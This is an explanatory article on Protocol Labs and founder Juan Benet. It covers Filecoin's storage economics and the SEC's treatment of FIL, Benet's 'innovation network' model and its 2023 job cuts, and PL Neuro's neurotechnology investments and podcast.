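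Capacity is a poor measure of how many people use Filecoin. The live network lets providers seal disk space that contains no client data and earn block rewards for it, so the 1 EiB was the space they had offered, not what anyone was paying them to store. The token rewards encouraged this, because a provider could do well from new tokens without having any customers. Under the 2017 plan, providers would have received 700 million FIL in the first six years regardless of the network's size. By launch, the pace of release depended partly on the network's growth, and Protocol Labs estimated that releasing 550 million in that time would require the network to reach about 160 EiB.

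Customers also need to get their files back reasonably quickly, which the original proofs do not test. ProbeLab's *Filecoin Onchain Cloud (FOC) Storage Performance* now tracks this for one newer storage service on the network by running test uploads and downloads with its providers.

### Is FIL a security?

The SAFT was supposed to settle this question by the time the tokens arrived. US regulators were sceptical from early on. In February 2018 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Jay Clayton, told the Senate, "I believe every ICO I've seen is a security". ICO, or initial coin offering, is the common name for a token sale, though Protocol Labs avoided the term. In March 2020 a federal court in New York blocked the messaging company Telegram from delivering tokens that it had sold in a similar two-stage arrangement. The judge treated the contract and the later resale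 of tokens as parts of one scheme, a reading that the SAFT was meant to avoid.

The SEC took action against businesses that dealt in FIL, but did not sue Protocol Labs over the token. In May 2023 its staff told Grayscale, an asset manager with a Filecoin fund, that FIL appeared to be a security. In June it sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase, alleging in both complaints that they were illegally trading unregistered securities, including FIL. After a change of government, the SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025 and the Binance case that May, before either court had decided whether FIL was a security.

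## What has Protocol Labs become, and what does Benet do now?

The token sale gave Protocol Labs enough money to fund other people's work as well as its own. It first invested in outside companies in 2017. Benet gives StarkWare as an example, a company whose cryptographic proofs let a blockchain check a large batch of transactions without repeating every calculation. Protocol Labs started a research grant programme in 2018. Protocol Labs Research's *Outreach* describes open grants, which gave researchers a lot of freedom, and targeted grants for people who answered a call for work on a particular problem.

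In his September 2023 talk in Iceland, which Protocol Labs transcribed, Benet recalled describing the company in those years as a "stellar nursery" for new projects and businesses. One of these, CoinList, had already become a separate company in 2017. Protocol Labs later called this process nucleation.

Filecoin took up most of 2019 and 2020. Around the time it launched, Benet decided to turn Protocol Labs from a single research company into what he calls an innovation network, a group of independent organisations that share funding, talent and services. The company announced the change in 2021 and began forming independent teams. In 2022 it expanded its investing and its accelerator programme. According to Protocol Labs' timeline, eight groups of newcomers completed a full-time induction course that year, and more than 150 teams came to its conference in Lisbon.

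### Why a network?

Benet sees what he calls an "innovation chasm" between universities and startups. Academics get credit for publishing new ideas, and companies get paid for selling products. Turning a promising paper into something that works outside the laboratory earns little credit or money, so he thinks many good ideas get stuck there. Startups could do this work, but they usually start at a later stage. The work also takes several teams trying different uses of the same idea, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

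His remedy is to support the whole path from early research to finished product. The network would invest in the startups that result and spend its returns on new research. He counts universities such as Stanford as innovation networks too, but says they usually have no way to put profits from successful companies back into research.

The model is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where the transistor's inventors worked. Benet admires it for managing every stage of the path, and says no single organisation has since matched the scale and predictability of its results. But Bell Labs is an awkward precedent because AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and its customers' bills helped pay for the research year after year. Benet points out that Bell Labs was "a system of organizations", but one dominant business supported that system. Protocol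 Labs has no comparable monopoly. Its scheduled release of FIL ended in October 2026, and startups can take a decade to pay their investors anything, and may never do so.

Benet hoped that blockchains might eventually pay for research. He said that if they became ten to a thousand times as valuable, they could fund it on the scale of a national government. But Filecoin's value has fallen since its 2021 peak.

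Benet thinks single companies are bad at supporting many kinds of research because the most profitable business takes resources from the others. He expects a good company culture to last five to ten years before it declines, or perhaps twenty if the company is very well run. In a network, one business can fail without dragging down the rest, and its staff can move to another project without losing everything they have built. Outside investors also share the costs and the profits.

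Benet concedes that a network coordinates less well on a single product, and he said that anyone who wants to move quickly on one should usually form a company. But he makes an exception for blockchains, because a blockchain that depends on one company for most of its development isn't really decentralised. He said that blockchains with many independent contributors had done better, but gave no examples or figures. Spreading the work also has a legal advantage that he did not mention, because it weakens the case that a token is a security under the Howey test.

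Independent organisations in a network also need a reason to help each other. In 2023 Benet was still trying to design an asset that would reward people across the network for creating value together.

### Alphabet against Y Combinator

Benet supports his case by comparing Alphabet, Google's parent company, with Y Combinator. Alphabet tried to develop long-term technologies inside one corporation. Y Combinator did not set out to do that, but Benet said it had produced much more for the money spent over the same period. He called the network model "astonishingly better".

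He gave no figures, and the claim about money depends on whose money he counts. Y Combinator put about $120,000 into Protocol Labs, which later raised $205.8 million in the Filecoin sale, about 1,700 times as much. Y Combinator looks extraordinarily efficient if Filecoin counts as a success that cost it $120,000, but not if the cost includes what everyone else paid. Alphabet pays for much more of its projects' development itself, so its spending is closer to their full cost.

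The two also do different jobs. Benet himself says that Y Combinator works with startups whose basic ideas people have already figured out, so its success can't support his claim that a network closes the gap between research and products. Alphabet has closed that gap at least once, when its laboratory DeepMind turned a research problem into AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and that biologists now use routinely. A fair comparison would follow projects that started at the same stage, count every investor's money and include the failures.

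There is little independent evidence of how well Protocol Labs' own network performs. The company built its best-known technical achievements, IPFS, libp2p and Filecoin, as a single company, so they support the old structure at least as much as the new one. Benet said in 2023 that he wanted a clear picture of the network's "conversion rates", meaning how many projects get from each stage to the next. Those rates would be useful evidence, especially if compared with the rates for similar startups outside the network. The 2023 entry in the company's public timeline mentions teams receiving investment and support, but has the letter X in place of the number.

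### The 2023 job cuts

On 3 February 2023 Benet told staff that Protocol Labs was cutting 89 roles, about 21% of its workforce. That implies roughly 420 staff before the cuts, up from about 100 after the token sale. In *Focusing our strategy to weather crypto winter*, Benet (2023) blamed high inflation, which had led to high interest rates and less investment, and a cryptocurrency slump that he expected to last longer than the industry had thought. The company had already reduced team budgets, infrastructure spending, investments and grants.

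Other companies' cuts support his explanation. The Block's *Protocol Labs trims 21% of staff* (2023) reported that the exchanges Coinbase and Crypto.com had each cut 20% of their staff and the lender Genesis had cut 30%. But a slump explains only why Protocol Labs could no longer afford so many people. The company had chosen to hire most of them during a boom, and Benet does not discuss in his letter whether it had grown too fast.

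The cuts also exposed a weakness in the network. Benet argues that independent organisations spread risk, but this works only if they don't all depend on the same thing. Most of Protocol Labs' projects were in cryptocurrency or close to it, so one slump could hurt many of them at once. The slump also hurt the services they shared, because Member Services and Network Goods, which supported the wider network, both lost staff. Benet promised to help those who lost their jobs find work elsewhere in the network, where he said many teams were hiring.

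Early research also lost funding. Protocol Labs Research paused its open grants after a large number of applications in 2022, having awarded more than $1 million. It continued some targeted funding, including a 2023 round for research on retrieving data privately. The pause is hard to reconcile with Benet's argument that the network should support the early work that startups and their investors neglect.

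### What belongs to the network?

Protocol Labs now counts more than 760 members in its network and calls them "independent teams" on the network's website. CCN's *Thank You to Our Sponsors*, a page from the 2026 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, gives the same number for a mixture of startups, investment funds, foundations, open source projects and service providers. The wording is almost identical to Protocol Labs' own, so the page is not independent confirmation. The company's main website still gives the number as "more than 600".

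Membership mainly helps founders get introductions to investors, book meetings with experts and find firms that help with hiring, legal work or security checks. Protocol Labs does not have to own a stake in a member, and members make their own decisions. In 2023 Benet said the network still needed a formal membership structure to identify which teams were involved. In the same talk he included the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the network, although neither was a Protocol Labs project.

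The count allows a rough check on one of Benet's targets. In February 2023 he wrote that Protocol Labs supported more than 300 companies. That September he said he wanted the network to grow from hundreds of teams to thousands within two to four years, and to tens of thousands by the end of the decade. The network has probably grown since then, but three years later it still had fewer than one thousand teams.

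Several parts of Protocol Labs have similar names. Protocol Labs, Inc. is the original company, and PL Capital is its investment arm. PL R&D, formerly Protocol Labs Research, works with outside scientists and has run the grant programme. PL Neuro is a project on neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure or change what the nervous system does.

The network also says on its website that founders have access to "more than $1 trillion capital" through PL Capital, a venture studio, accelerators and other investors. At most, this is the total managed by investors in Protocol Labs' wider circle, not money that Protocol Labs itself has to invest. It is a poor guide to how much a founder will get.

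Benet divides the funds he wants into green and blue. Green funds are ordinary investment funds that seek a profit. Blue funds pay for work that benefits the public but may never make a profit. He thought green funds could draw on the world's existing investors but that blue funding was "a pretty broken system". He hoped for hundreds of large blue funds by 2030. Blue funds matter most to his argument because early research rarely pays its funders back.

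### Neurotechnology

PL Neuro supports research, invests in companies and tries to build up the field as a whole, according to Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026). The newsletter says Protocol Labs has "set the bar on field-building", but it produced the issue in partnership with PL Neuro, so the praise is weak evidence.

Sean Escola, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist, leads the work. He previously ran a laboratory at Columbia University and co-founded Herophilus, a drug discovery company that grew brain tissue from patients' stem cells. His personal website, *Sean Escola*, gives his job as Neurotech and NeuroAI Lead, while Deep Tech Week's *Sean Escola* calls him Chief Neuroscientist and Venture Partner, which suggests that he helps choose investments as well as research. He also wrote a PL Neuro roadmap for bringing neurotechnology into consumer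 products, which *Neurotech Notables #56* (Naveen, 2026) listed in June.

PL Neuro also runs *Neuro Atlas*, a free website that tracks scientific milestones, technical progress and investment in neurotechnology. *Neuro Atlas* warns that Protocol Labs and PL Capital own, or may own, stakes in the companies and funds it features. Such investors have a reason to make the field look active, but the investment figures are fairly cautious. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) covers brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it. By late November it listed 78 funding rounds at 31 companies, worth $4.32 billion in total. The total excludes any round whose money might also appear in another round.

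Science Corporation is one of the largest companies in the index. Max Hodak founded it in 2021 after four years as president of Neuralink, a BCI company. Its first product, PRIMA, is for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys light-sensing cells in the retina. Glasses with a camera send images to a chip under the retina, and the chip stimulates surviving cells further along the path to the brain. Patients can recover enough sight to read letters and words.

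Science raised $400 million in November 2026. *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) reports that the round valued Science at $3.5 billion and that the company will use the money to sell PRIMA in more of Europe and prepare a US launch. PRIMA is already available in Germany. Science is also working on an implant that would connect living neurons on a chip to the brain, but has not yet tried it in people.

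Protocol Labs' neurotechnology fund, PLC Neurotech, took part in the round, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026). Preqin's investment database entry *Science Corporation* lists PL Capital instead, so the fund is probably part of PL Capital. Neither source gives the amount it invested. The other investors included Khosla Ventures, the hospital company Tenet Healthcare and Y Combinator.

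The round is good evidence that PLC Neurotech backed a company that other investors value, but much weaker evidence that Protocol Labs' network helped the company succeed. Hodak already had experience, contacts and a record at Neuralink, and Science had raised $47 million by July 2021. Protocol Labs could claim more credit if it had helped a less established team turn neglected research into a product.

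### What does Benet do now?

Protocol Labs introduced Benet as its founder and chief executive at the September 2023 talk. Its 2026 announcement of his podcast gives no job title, and his profile at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes him only as the founder. The institute also lists talks he gave in 2024 and 2025 on speeding up neurotechnology, so the podcast continued an existing interest.

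The first episode of the *Juan Benet Podcast*, released on 5 May 2026, was a nearly two-hour interview with Hodak. It covered both PRIMA and the implant with living neurons, as well as how Science does research quickly. Protocol Labs' *Announcing the Juan Benet Podcast* disclosed that PLC Neurotech had already invested in Science. Benet's company's fund would therefore benefit from the success of some of the people he interviews, which is relevant to listeners when he discusses a product's prospects.

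His next guest, Ben Rapoport, co-founded Precision Neuroscience, which makes an implant that rests on the surface of the brain without piercing it. Surgeons insert it through a one-millimetre-wide slit in the skull. According to the episode notes (Benet, 2026, *Juan Benet Podcast*), more than 85 patients had used the device in clinical studies, and the company planned wireless implants for 2027.

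The third guest, Jacques Carolan, directs neurotechnology programmes worth £119 million at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government body that funds ambitious research. Part of their conversation covered why separate teams do better than a single integrated company when the technology is very uncertain. This is close to Benet's case for a network, but it also suggests a narrower case, that a network is useful for finding out what works and a company for building it afterwards.

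Benet has given both medical and more speculative reasons for backing neurotechnology. In 2023 he argued that people can delay or hasten new technologies but not stop them, so the order in which they arrive matters. He thought artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, might come first and called it "very risky". He therefore wanted to slow AI down and speed BCIs up, though he did not explain how BCIs would make AI safer. The 2026 podcast announcement starts with medicine, saying that neurotechnology could restore sight, hearing, speech and movement to millions of people and later enhance healthy brains. It mentions AI only as something brains might connect to, and does not call for slowing it. PL Neuro even aims to accelerate "neuro AI", research that links neuroscience and AI, although Escola says he wants to use it to make AI more robust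 and better aligned with people. This change of emphasis doesn't show that Benet has abandoned his earlier view.

He also argued in 2023 that too few people were working on BCIs and the world needed ten to a hundred companies like Science instead of one or two. That argument is somewhat weaker now. Partway through 2026, before Science's latest round, Neurotech Futures counted more than $700 million of investment in 25 implant companies. An extra investor probably makes less difference to a company like Science now than in 2023, and more difference to early research that is still too uncertain for ordinary funds.
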